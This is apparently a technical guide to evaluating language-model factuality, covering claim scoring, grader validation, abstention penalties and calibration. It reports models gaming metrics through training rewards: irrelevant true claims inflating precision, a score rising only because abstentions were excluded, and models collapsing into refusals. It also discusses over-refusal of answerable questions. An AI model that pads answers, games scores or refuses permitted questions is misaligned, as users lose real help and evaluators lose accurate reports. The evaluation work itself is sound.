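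The choice of K strongly affects scores, and it usually depends on which models are in the test. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the models' answers, which was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for a set of ordinary ChatGPT prompts. Adding a model that makes many claims per answer raises K and lowers every concise model's score. *Only Say What You Know* describes K as the median number of supported claims, which is lower, so F1@K scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the questions are the same.

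A better measure of completeness starts from what the answer ought to include. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, retrieve documents about each question, extract facts from them, and have a model rate each fact for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. Recall is the share of these facts that the answer covers, with more weight for the important ones. For example, if two facts have a weight of 1 and two have a weight of 0.25, an answer with only the first two has an unweighted recall of 50% and a weighted recall of 80%.

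Jafari and colleagues tried this on 200 of LongFact's 2,280 prompts and found that a model didn't need to write long answers to cover the main facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the longest answers and had 44% recall and 29% precision, while GPT-4o mini had 43% recall and 39% precision. Precision was low for every model, mostly because the retrieved documents didn't mention the claims rather than because they contradicted them.

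To measure completeness as IMDA recommends, an organisation can have an expert list the required claims for each question. It should report completeness and the claim-level error rate side by side, because a combined score doesn't show which of them changed.

An answer can include every required claim, all of them true, and still be wrong as a whole. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) criticises these methods for treating an answer as a flat list of facts and ignoring how it orders and groups them. For example, if a tenant must write to the landlord before applying to a tribunal, an answer that describes both steps correctly but in the wrong order could pass every check on its individual claims. If the order matters, testers should make it a separate required claim.

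### True claims that don't answer the question

Claim-by-claim scores also reward true statements that are irrelevant to the question. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, when they tried to reproduce five published methods for training models to be more factual. They rebuilt each method in its original setup but could not fully reproduce any of the five. They then applied all five to one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the results on the same biographies, general instructions and short questions. None of the methods made the model substantially more accurate.

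This doesn't prove that the methods can't work. Amatya and colleagues trained each one only once, on a small model and often for less time than its inventors had. In one case they did about a tenth of the published training. For testers, the more important result is how much the scores changed when the researchers scored the same answers differently:

| Change in scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Leave out claims irrelevant to the prompt | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on general instructions |
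| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points, and the methods' ranking changes |
| Set K from a different group of models | F1@K can shift by more than 0.1 |
| Leave out answers with no checkable claims | One method's precision on general instructions rises from 10% to 78% |

The first two rows are for models that wrote long answers. The last row is for a method that taught the model to reply in a word or two, so most of its answers contained no checkable claim. That method had the highest precision on biographies, with an average of 0.6 claims per answer. A test plan should therefore specify how to score answers without claims, and call for reporting the average number of claims next to the error rate.

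Depending on the training method, 36% to 46% of the long biographies contained at least one claim that was true but irrelevant. For example, one model's biography of a garden designer called Diego Suarez contained a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by general statements that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. Over 90% of its claims counted as supported. One of the five training methods encouraged irrelevant claims, because its reward depended mainly on how many claims the evidence supported.

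The drop of 4 to 15 points is an upper bound, because the model that judged relevance was too strict. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of claims themselves, their shared labels matched the model's for 99% of the claims it had kept but only 55% of those it had removed.

OpenAI's relevance rule probably wouldn't have marked the claims about garden designers as irrelevant. It counts a claim as relevant if its subject appears in the prompt or is related to something that does, and this prompt had called Suarez a garden designer. A stricter rule would count a claim as relevant only if it gives the user something they asked for. But irrelevant claims can still be false, and users may believe them. Testers should check every claim and report the error rate both with and without the irrelevant ones.

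Splitting answers into claims also adds some noise. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. To compare two models, testers should score both with the same grader, sources and settings, and repeat the scoring on some answers to see how much the result varies by chance. They should test separately how often the grader's verdicts are right.

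### Checking an answer against a document

When a model has to answer from a supplied document, the grader checks each claim against that document instead of searching the web. This grounding check is usually cheaper, and the evidence stays the same from one test to the next.

Some tests have a model judge the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims. In the grounding part of the FACTS suite, two judge models each decide whether the document supports the whole answer and whether the answer meets the request. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer that the company faced challenges which affected its revenue is fully grounded but useless, so it fails. The first version of the test, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), disqualified such answers before checking their grounding. Judging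 whole answers gives a response-level error rate directly, but testers still have to split an answer to find out which claims failed.

A grounded answer can be false if its source document is wrong. For example, Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI said Sajid Nadiadwala had won various awards for a debut director for his film *Kick*. Wikipedia's text made the same claim, but a table in Wikipedia listed only one award, and the news article that the text cited didn't support the claim. An organisation's documents can also be wrong, such as when an outdated leaflet is still on its website.

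A claim can copy a document's words and still not be grounded in it. For example, Wikipedia quoted a journalist, by name, predicting that Chadwick Boseman's achievements would prove heroic, and PerplexityAI repeated the prediction as its own statement. The grader should therefore check who made a statement as well as whether the words match. A citation isn't evidence of support either. In Min and colleagues' results, 36% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences had citations, and so did 38% of its unsupported ones. Testers can run the same grounding check on each cited page.

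Grounded answers can also be incomplete. Under the invented deposit rule, landlords have 14 days if the tenant accepts the deductions and 30 if not. Suppose a tenant who disputes the deductions asks about the deadline, and the assistant says only that landlords have 14 days if the tenant accepts the deductions. The claim is true and the guidance supports it, but it doesn't answer the tenant's question. To catch this omission, a checker needs a list of the claims the answer must include.

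Because a supplied document can be wrong, testers should check important claims against both the document and an independent source. Comparing the two results helps testers tell whether an error came from the document or the model.

| Supported by the document? | True? | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None, unless the answer is incomplete or irrelevant |
| Yes | No | The document is wrong or out of date, or the search found the wrong one |
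| No | Yes | The model added something from memory |
| No | No | The model misread the document or invented the claim |

For the tenant-advice assistant, claims in the last three rows count as factual errors. A claim in the second row would pass if the user had only asked what the document stated, but tenants want to know the actual rule. Retraining the model won't fix this kind of error, so the testers should report it to whoever maintains the guidance.

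## Checking the grader

A measured error rate depends on the grader as well as the model. If the grader flags true claims or misses false ones, that rate will be wrong however carefully the testers chose their questions. Testers therefore need to know the grader's own error rate before they rely on it.

### How a grader distorts the error rate

Two numbers describe a grader that marks claims right or wrong. Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that it flags, and specificity is the share of right claims that it passes. (Some papers define both the other way round, with "correct" as the thing to detect.)

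Suppose the tenant-advice assistant makes 6,000 claims, 2% of them wrong, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. These numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Right claims | 294 | 5,586 | 5,880 |
| Total | 402 | 5,598 | 6,000 |

The grader reports an error rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and 73% of its flags are false. There are 49 right claims for every wrong one, so false flags outnumber real errors even though the grader passes 95% of right claims. False flags distort the response-level error rate more. If they are independent, an answer with ten right claims has a 40% chance of at least one false flag.

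False flags also make models look more alike than they are, as faulty reference answers do. If a new version halved the true error rate to 1%, the rate this grader reports would fall by only 13%, to 5.9%. Once more than a third of a model's claims are wrong, the bias reverses and this grader reports too few errors.

### Exact matching, people and models

The simplest grader is a program that compares an answer with the reference answer. It is cheap to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it rejects correct answers over harmless differences, such as "Kasur" when the reference answer is "Kasur District", or "approximately 160 million" when it is "159.2 million". Both examples come from answers that Calderon and colleagues collected. A looser program can accept an answer if either text contains the other, but Amatya and colleagues point out that this can credit incomplete answers.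 It would also accept "It wasn't Kasur District", which contains the reference answer.

Counting shared words works badly for long answers, because changing one date makes an answer false but leaves almost every word in place. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which such scores sometimes rose when researchers added more errors to a summary. Exact matching still works well for multiple-choice questions and for numbers with a fixed tolerance.

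People can weigh evidence and notice that a question is faulty, but they are slow, they overlook plausible errors and they disagree with each other. When two researchers in Amatya's team separately labelled 300 claims using the same search results, they agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim only 78% of the time. Gharsallah's team cites a review of 80 hard examples on which three of the best automatic methods had all disagreed with the human label. The human label was wrong in 35 of them.

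Model graders can handle different wordings and thousands of claims, but they can be too literal. One answer said Heinrich Greinacher had discovered a circuit, and GPT-5 marked it wrong, probably because the question was who had developed it. Model graders may also rely on their own memory instead of the evidence, or treat missing evidence as proof of an error. In the audit of 300 claims, the researchers judged the claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so about a third of those rejections were wrong.

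The choice of grading model matters a lot. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked dozens of models to write his biography, listed the false statements, and had five models check the biographies for them.

| Grader | False statements found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 72% |
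| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 99% |

Claude Opus 4.5 found slightly more of the false statements than Gemini 3 Pro, but more than a quarter of its flags were wrong. The task was also easier than real fact-checking, because the graders had the list of false statements and only had to recognise them.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Developers often justify a grader by reporting how often it agrees with people. For GPT-5, OpenAI had people independently assess claims that its grader had extracted from answers, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did, and said this gave it confidence in the grader.

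The argument has some merit, since a disagreement doesn't count against the grader if the person was wrong. But finding more errors is evidence of high sensitivity and only weak evidence about specificity, because a grader that flagged every claim would also find more errors than people do. Inspecting only the disagreements also can't reveal errors that both the grader and the people missed. OpenAI gives no counts and doesn't say whether the inspectors knew which verdict was the grader's.

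The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other figures. The grader flagged between 4.5% and 12.9% of claims, depending on which model wrote them. If people checked a random sample, claims that only the grader flagged could make up at most 12.9% of it, and the other disagreements, at least 12.1% of the sample, would be claims that only the people flagged. So either people wrongly flagged many true claims, the sample wasn't random, or some of the disagreements involved "unsure" verdicts. OpenAI may well have included extra flagged claims, which would be sensible. But without knowing how it chose the claims, nobody can use the 75% to work out the grader's sensitivity or specificity, or to correct the published error rates.

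Agreement between two models is even weaker evidence. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 grade the same 4,160 short answers, and their labels matched on 98.2%. This is good evidence that the choice between these two graders hardly affected the results. It doesn't show that the labels were right, because both models had the same instructions and reference answers, and a faulty reference answer would cause errors in both sets of labels. When the researchers examined the disagreements, they usually preferred Gemini's label, which they found unsurprising because they had refined the instructions using Gemini.

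Other graders agree much less. When Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, as the grader, up to a third of the labels on the same TruthfulQA answers changed. No tested model's accuracy moved by more than about six points, so many of the changes must have cancelled out or only moved answers between "incorrect" and "not attempted". Part of the difference from the 98.2% probably comes from the questions, because Calderon's team wrote theirs to have one short answer, while TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions can be answered in many ways.

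Raw agreement is particularly misleading when errors are rare. In the invented example, a useless grader that passed every claim would agree with the truth 98% of the time. The grader described above, which finds 90% of the errors, would agree only 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

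A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The useless grader scores 0 and the other grader scores about 0.40. The two researchers who agreed on 78% of claims had a kappa of 0.50. But kappa depends on how common errors are, and it doesn't distinguish missed errors from false flags, so testers should report sensitivity and specificity as well.

### Planting errors in correct answers

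Testers can measure part of a grader's performance without waiting for real errors. They take answers known to be correct, change some of the facts, and check whether the grader detects the changes. Gharsallah and colleagues did this with 100 questions from Google searches. They had a model paraphrase each reference answer, then write four more versions, each with more facts changed than the last. A good grader should give each version a lower score than the one before it.

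Six models that graded each answer as a whole followed the changes only moderately well, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.74, where −1 would be perfect. Methods that split answers into claims did better, at −0.82 to −0.87. The two groups used largely different models, but Llama 3.3 70B appeared in both. It scored −0.74 when it graded whole answers and −0.83 when it only split them into claims, which a small specialised model then compared. The experiments date from 2025 and mostly used small models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's best graders, but the results do support checking long answers claim by claim.

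The intended ranking of the answers doesn't always show whether they answer the question correctly. For example, one question asked who the United States won its independence from. The first three altered answers gave the wrong date for the adoption of the Declaration of Independence, and the third also called Independence Day an unofficial holiday, but all three correctly named the British. Only the last named Spain. A grader that passed the first three would have missed several false claims but been right that they answered the question. Testers should therefore decide whether they are testing for any error or only for major ones, and plant errors to match.

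Planted errors measure only the share of errors a grader catches. To measure how often it flags correct answers, testers also need correct answers that they have reworded without changing the facts. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a model's own, so testers should use them alongside a sample of real answers.

### Correcting the reported rate

If testers know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the error rate it reports. Let p be the true error rate and q the reported one. The grader's flags consist of the wrong claims it catches and the right claims it flags by mistake:

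q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, p = (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85 = 2%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader.

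That uncertainty can be large. In the example, the corrected error rate would be 0.8% if the specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.95, and 3.1% if it were 0.96. If the specificity were below about 0.93, the formula would give a negative error rate. People would have to check about 1,800 correct claims to estimate the specificity to within one percentage point.

A grader may also be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this using the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 when it graded Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.53 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B's. On maths questions, it scored 0.64 and 0.67. When Fiedler used the grader's accuracy on one model to correct the results for both, one comparison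 ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Testers who want to compare two models should therefore have people check some answers from each.

### Combining model grades with human checks

A model can grade every claim but makes mistakes, while people are more reliable but can check only a few. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. People check a random sample of claims that the model has also graded, and testers use the gap between the two results to correct the model's overall rate:

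estimate = model's rate on all claims − (model's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose the grading model flags 6.7% of 6,000 claims. People then check a separate random sample of 600 claims from the same answers. The grading model flags 41 of these (6.8%), and people find 13 wrong (2.2%). The estimated error rate is 6.7% − (6.8% − 2.2%), or about 2%. This method treats the human verdicts as correct and doesn't require a separate estimate of sensitivity or specificity.

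A refined version, called PPI++, gives the model less weight when its verdicts are noisy:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (model's rate on all claims − model's rate on the sample)

If λ is 1, this is the same as the first formula, and if λ is 0, it ignores the model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the value of λ that makes the estimate most precise, about 0.24 here. It also proves that, in large samples, even the first formula is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

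The table applies these methods to the running example, in which the true error rate is 2%. It also includes a design that uses the model's verdicts to choose which claims people check. Each row uses 600 human checks, and the margins are for 95% confidence.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction, with a random sample | ±2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, first formula | ±1.9 points |
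| Human verdicts on a random sample, ignoring the model | ±1.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.0 points |
| Human checks of 200 flagged and 400 passed claims, weighted | ±0.6 points |

The first two methods are worse than ignoring the grader's 6,000 verdicts, because its false flags add more noise than its correct flags remove. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction beats human checks alone, which is strict at low error rates. With 2% of claims wrong and equal sensitivity and specificity, both would have to exceed 98%. PPI++ helps a little, making 600 human checks worth about 755. If the grader's specificity were 99.5%, they would be worth over 1,600, so reducing false flags is probably the best way to improve this grader.

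The last method does best because real errors are concentrated among the flagged claims. Suppose people find 54 errors in the 200 flagged claims (27%) and one in the 400 passed claims (0.25%). Testers weight each result by its share of all claims:

(6.7% × 27%) + (93.3% × 0.25%) ≈ 2.0%

The estimated sensitivity is 89%, but this is only a rough figure because a second error among the passed claims would have lowered it to 79%. Checking only the flagged claims would leave out every error the grader missed.

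All these methods depend on how testers choose the claims that people check. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered inference assumes that sampling doesn't depend on earlier results. Testers who keep adding claims until the estimate looks good break that assumption. Reusing last month's human checks is also risky. Lee's team shows that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the error rate has changed since then. The Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid, but only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

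### How to validate a grader

For the tenant-advice assistant, the testers could validate a model grader as follows:

1. **Write the rules.** They decide how to grade partial answers, hedged claims and missing evidence, and try out the grader's instructions on practice claims. They keep those claims out of the validation sample, because otherwise they would be testing the grader on examples they had used to improve it.
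2. **Choose the claims.** They draw flagged and passed claims at random from each stratum and each model they want to compare, and record how many they took from each group so that they can weight the results.
3. **Blind the graders.** They remove model names and version numbers, shuffle the answers, and hide the model grader's verdicts from the people. The people see the question, the claim, the surrounding sentences and the evidence. The model grader doesn't see which model wrote an answer either.
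4. **Grade twice.** Two people grade each claim separately, and the testers report how often they agree.
5. **Settle disputes.** A housing lawyer decides each disputed claim from the evidence without knowing who gave which verdict, and writes down the reason. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the claim stays undecided. The lawyer also rechecks some claims that everyone agreed on, since they may all have made the same mistake. If a dispute exposes an unclear rule, the testers rewrite it and regrade every claim it affects.
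6. **Calculate the results.** They work out sensitivity and specificity for each model, and for each language and topic where the sample is large enough. If the grader misses too many errors on legal deadlines, people grade those claims instead.
7. **Freeze the grader.** They record the exact model version, instructions, settings and search tool, and save every answer and verdict. A provider can change a model without changing its name, so they choose a dated version where possible. If they have to replace the grader, they run the old and new ones on the same human-checked claims first. If the two differ, they regrade the saved answers before comparing new results with old ones.

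## Scoring wrong answers, refusals and guesses

The grader marks each response to a short question as correct, incorrect or, if the model abstains, "not attempted". A hedged answer such as "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1932" counts as an attempt because it still gives the user a date.

Many tests report only accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. An abstention scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. If a model guesses on 100 questions it doesn't know, with a 5% chance of being right on each, it will add about five correct answers to its score while giving its users about 95 false ones.

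### Six ways to score the same answers

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 38 wrong, and abstains on 2. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. In the formulas, N is the number of questions, c the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c ÷ N | 60% | 50% | A |
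| Accuracy on attempted questions | c ÷ (c + i) | 61% | 83% | B |
| F-score | 2c ÷ (N + c + i) | 60.6% | 62.5% | B |
| Share of all questions answered wrongly | i ÷ N | 38% | 10% | B |
| AA hallucination rate | i ÷ (N − c) | 95% | 20% | B |
| Omniscience Index | 100 × (c − i) ÷ N | 22 | 40 | B |

The F-score, which OpenAI used for SimpleQA, is the harmonic mean of the first two measures. The last two come from AA-Omniscience, a test that Jackson and colleagues built at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In AA-Omniscience, partially correct answers count towards N but not towards c or i.

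A scores higher than B only on accuracy. It gives ten more right answers but also 28 more wrong ones, so B is the better choice unless wrong answers do little harm.

A model can do well on most of these measures without being very useful. If it answers one easy question correctly and abstains on the other 99, its accuracy on attempted questions is 100%. The F-score prevents this because it also depends on the share of all questions answered correctly. But like F1@K for long answers, it still rewards guessing. Any extra attempt with a better than 31% chance of being right raises B's expected score. If B guessed on the 40 questions it had declined and got 14 right, its F-score would rise from 62.5% to 64%, but its wrong answers would rise from 10 to 36.

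The AA hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. It measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know, not how often users get a false answer. A model with 97 right answers and three wrong ones has a rate of 100% because it never abstained, while a model that knows nothing and always abstains has a rate of 0%. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If B learned the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it would still give ten wrong answers, but its rate would go up from 20% to 33%.

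### SimpleQA results for GPT-5

The results OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025 are dated, but they show how much an accuracy score can leave out. The models answered SimpleQA questions without web search. The "Wrong" column gives what OpenAI calls the "hallucination rate", abstentions are the share left after right and wrong answers, and the last column applies the Artificial Analysis formula to the same results.

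| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| OpenAI o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |

o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy than its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, but gave almost three times as many wrong answers because it hardly ever abstained. The hallucination rate for gpt-5-thinking is either 40% or 89%, depending on which of the two definitions is used.

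### Leaving refusals out of the denominator

KnowRL is one of the five training methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce. Its inventors reported that training raised a model's SimpleQA score from 1.92 to 4.56 out of 100. Amatya's team ran the released model and found a bigger rise, from 2.00 to 5.71. They also found that the model abstained on most of the questions and that the score left abstentions out of its denominator, so the score rose simply because the model answered fewer questions.

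In a hypothetical test, a model gets 20 of 1,000 questions right and 980 wrong, so it scores 2%. If it learns to abstain on 700 of them and gets 17 of the other 300 right, its score rises to 5.7%, though it gives three fewer right answers. Users benefit from getting 697 fewer wrong answers, but the model has only become more cautious, and anyone who saw just the score would think it knew more.

The team's comparison of all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct included 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The table shows results for the original model and three of the trained versions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the team's accuracy and abstention figures.

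| Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 18.1% | 5.7% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 6.6% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

FLAME has the best accuracy on attempted questions, and FactGRPO has the best F-score even though it answered more than half the questions wrongly. A report that gave only one of these measures could have ranked either first. Reporting the number of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions avoids this problem, because readers can calculate any of the measures from those three counts.

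### A penalty for wrong answers

A test can discourage guessing by taking points away for errors. Kalai and colleagues, whose 2025 paper also contains the argument about rare facts, propose choosing a confidence threshold t and telling the model about it in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

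p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Multiplying this expected score by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The table applies different thresholds to models A and B, assuming that their answers stay the same. In practice, a model might abstain more often if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

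| Threshold t | Points lost per wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 47.3 | 46.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 22 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −54 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −282 | −40 |

The first row is plain accuracy, and the row for 0.5 is the Omniscience Index. Model A scores higher until the threshold reaches about 0.26. At a threshold of 0.9, both models score below zero, so users would be better off with an assistant that never answered.

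The threshold should depend on the harm a wrong answer does. For the tenant-advice assistant, the testers might decide that one wrong legal deadline does enough harm to cancel the good done by nine right ones, and so set the threshold at 0.9. For routine questions, they might choose 0.5.

KnowRL's training reward follows the same rule. Its correctness part gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 1 from each gives 1, 0 and −2, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a confidence threshold of two-thirds. A weak model's confidence in its answer to a SimpleQA question rarely reaches that threshold, so abstaining on most of them was sensible under this reward. The mistake was to use a scoring method that treated those abstentions as evidence of knowledge.

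### What leading models score

AA-Omniscience tests models on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, and they are told that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

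Scores rose quickly over the following year. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's AA hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 points higher. Astra therefore answered more questions correctly and guessed less often on the rest. In October the company released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and leaves out those that had become too easy. It now calls the index the Net Score. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48 when version 1.1 launched (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

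Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows Claude Fable 5.2 in first place by late 2026, with a Net Score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which makes its AA hallucination rate roughly 57%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. All three models ran at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on a different version of the test, but Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, so these figures don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than its predecessor.

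Google's models behave very differently. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had the third lowest, at 8%, so a low rate doesn't indicate how much a model knows.

The gap in false answers is smaller than hallucination rates of 57% and 4% suggest. Fable 5.2 gave false answers to about 12% of all questions, and the two Gemini models to at most 4%. Fable 5.2 also has a higher Net Score, which subtracts one point per error. A stricter penalty could change the ranking. At 3 points per error, Fable 5.2 would score about 43, while a hypothetical model with 50% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would get 2% of all questions wrong and score 44.

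Artificial Analysis also feeds these results into its overall Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Under this weighting, a strong model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and nine abstentions scores 10.04 of the 15 available points. If it then correctly answers one of the nine questions it had declined, its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60% and its score falls to 10.00.

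### Objections to penalising errors

The choice of penalty is partly a matter of judgement, and it can change which model scores higher. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 at high effort had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate, so it answered about 22% wrongly. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, Haiku scores −6 and GPT-5 scores −10. With a half-point penalty, GPT-5 scores 14 and Haiku scores 5. Going back to accuracy alone wouldn't avoid the choice, because that sets the penalty at zero. Testers can publish scores at two or three penalties and let readers pick the one that suits their use.

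A more practical worry is that users dislike refusals. An assistant that keeps saying it doesn't know could lose its users to a rival that guesses. The rule can take this into account. If a wrong answer costs k points and an abstention costs d, answering pays when:

p > (k − d) ÷ (k + 1)

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, deducting half a point for an abstention lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 75% to about 63%. An abstention can also be helpful if, for example, the tenant-advice assistant links to the official guidance or asks whether the tenant disputes the deductions. People may well accept more refusals once they learn they can trust the answers they get, but this needs testing with real users.

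The rule can expose overconfidence because the score depends only on what the model answers. Models' confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had its 92% hallucination rate on a test whose instructions told it to abstain unless it was confident. A model that is 95% sure of everything will answer every question even at a threshold of 0.9. The points it loses for wrong answers will show testers that it is overconfident, but the penalty won't correct the problem.

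A model that never answers would have scored zero on AA-Omniscience at launch, enough for fourth place out of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider it rare in practice, since every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. The limitation matters more if developers train on the score. When Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL with the released learning rate, or skipped a preliminary training stage, the model collapsed into refusals. A run that kept the preliminary stage didn't collapse, so rewarding abstention doesn't have to cause this, but the result is sensitive to the training setup. A test plan that limits only the number of wrong answers would pass a model that answers nothing, so it also needs to require a minimum share of questions answered.

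### Refusing too often

A model over-refuses if it abstains on questions it would probably have answered correctly. A tester can detect this by asking the declined questions again and telling the model to give its best guess. Counting abstentions alone doesn't reveal over-refusal, because some abstentions are justified.

Suppose model B guesses on each of the 40 questions it declined. If eight of the guesses are right (20%), abstaining was the better choice at any threshold above 0.2. If 28 are right (70%), abstaining was too cautious for a threshold of 0.5 but about right for 0.75. Some guesses will be right by luck, so it helps to ask each question several times.

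The Llama results allow a rough version of this check. The original model abstained on 81.2% of the questions and got 3.4% of them right. The FAITH version never abstained and got 4.9% right. That gain of only 1.5 points suggests that the original model could have correctly answered only about 2% of the questions it declined. FAITH's training changed the model in other ways too, but the results give little sign that the original refused too often on SimpleQA.

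Testers should also record why a model abstained, because different causes have different remedies. The model may lack the information, the question may omit a necessary detail, a search may have failed, or the model may have misclassified a harmless question as dangerous. Testers should also count abstentions separately for each stratum. If the tenant-advice assistant answers 95% of questions in the main language and 60% in the second, its error rate could be the same in both while tenants who use the second language get much less help.

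### Testing stated confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Testers can check this by asking for a confidence score with each answer, grouping the answers into confidence bands and comparing each band's average confidence with its accuracy. The standard prompt for HLE-Diamond, a hard 1,000-question exam, already requires a confidence score along with an explanation and an answer. The table uses invented results for 500 answers.

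| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 300 | 96% | 85% | 11 points |
| 70–89% | 120 | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| 50–69% | 60 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Below 50% | 20 | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each band, is 10.8 points. Here the model is overconfident, particularly in the bands where users would be most likely to believe it.

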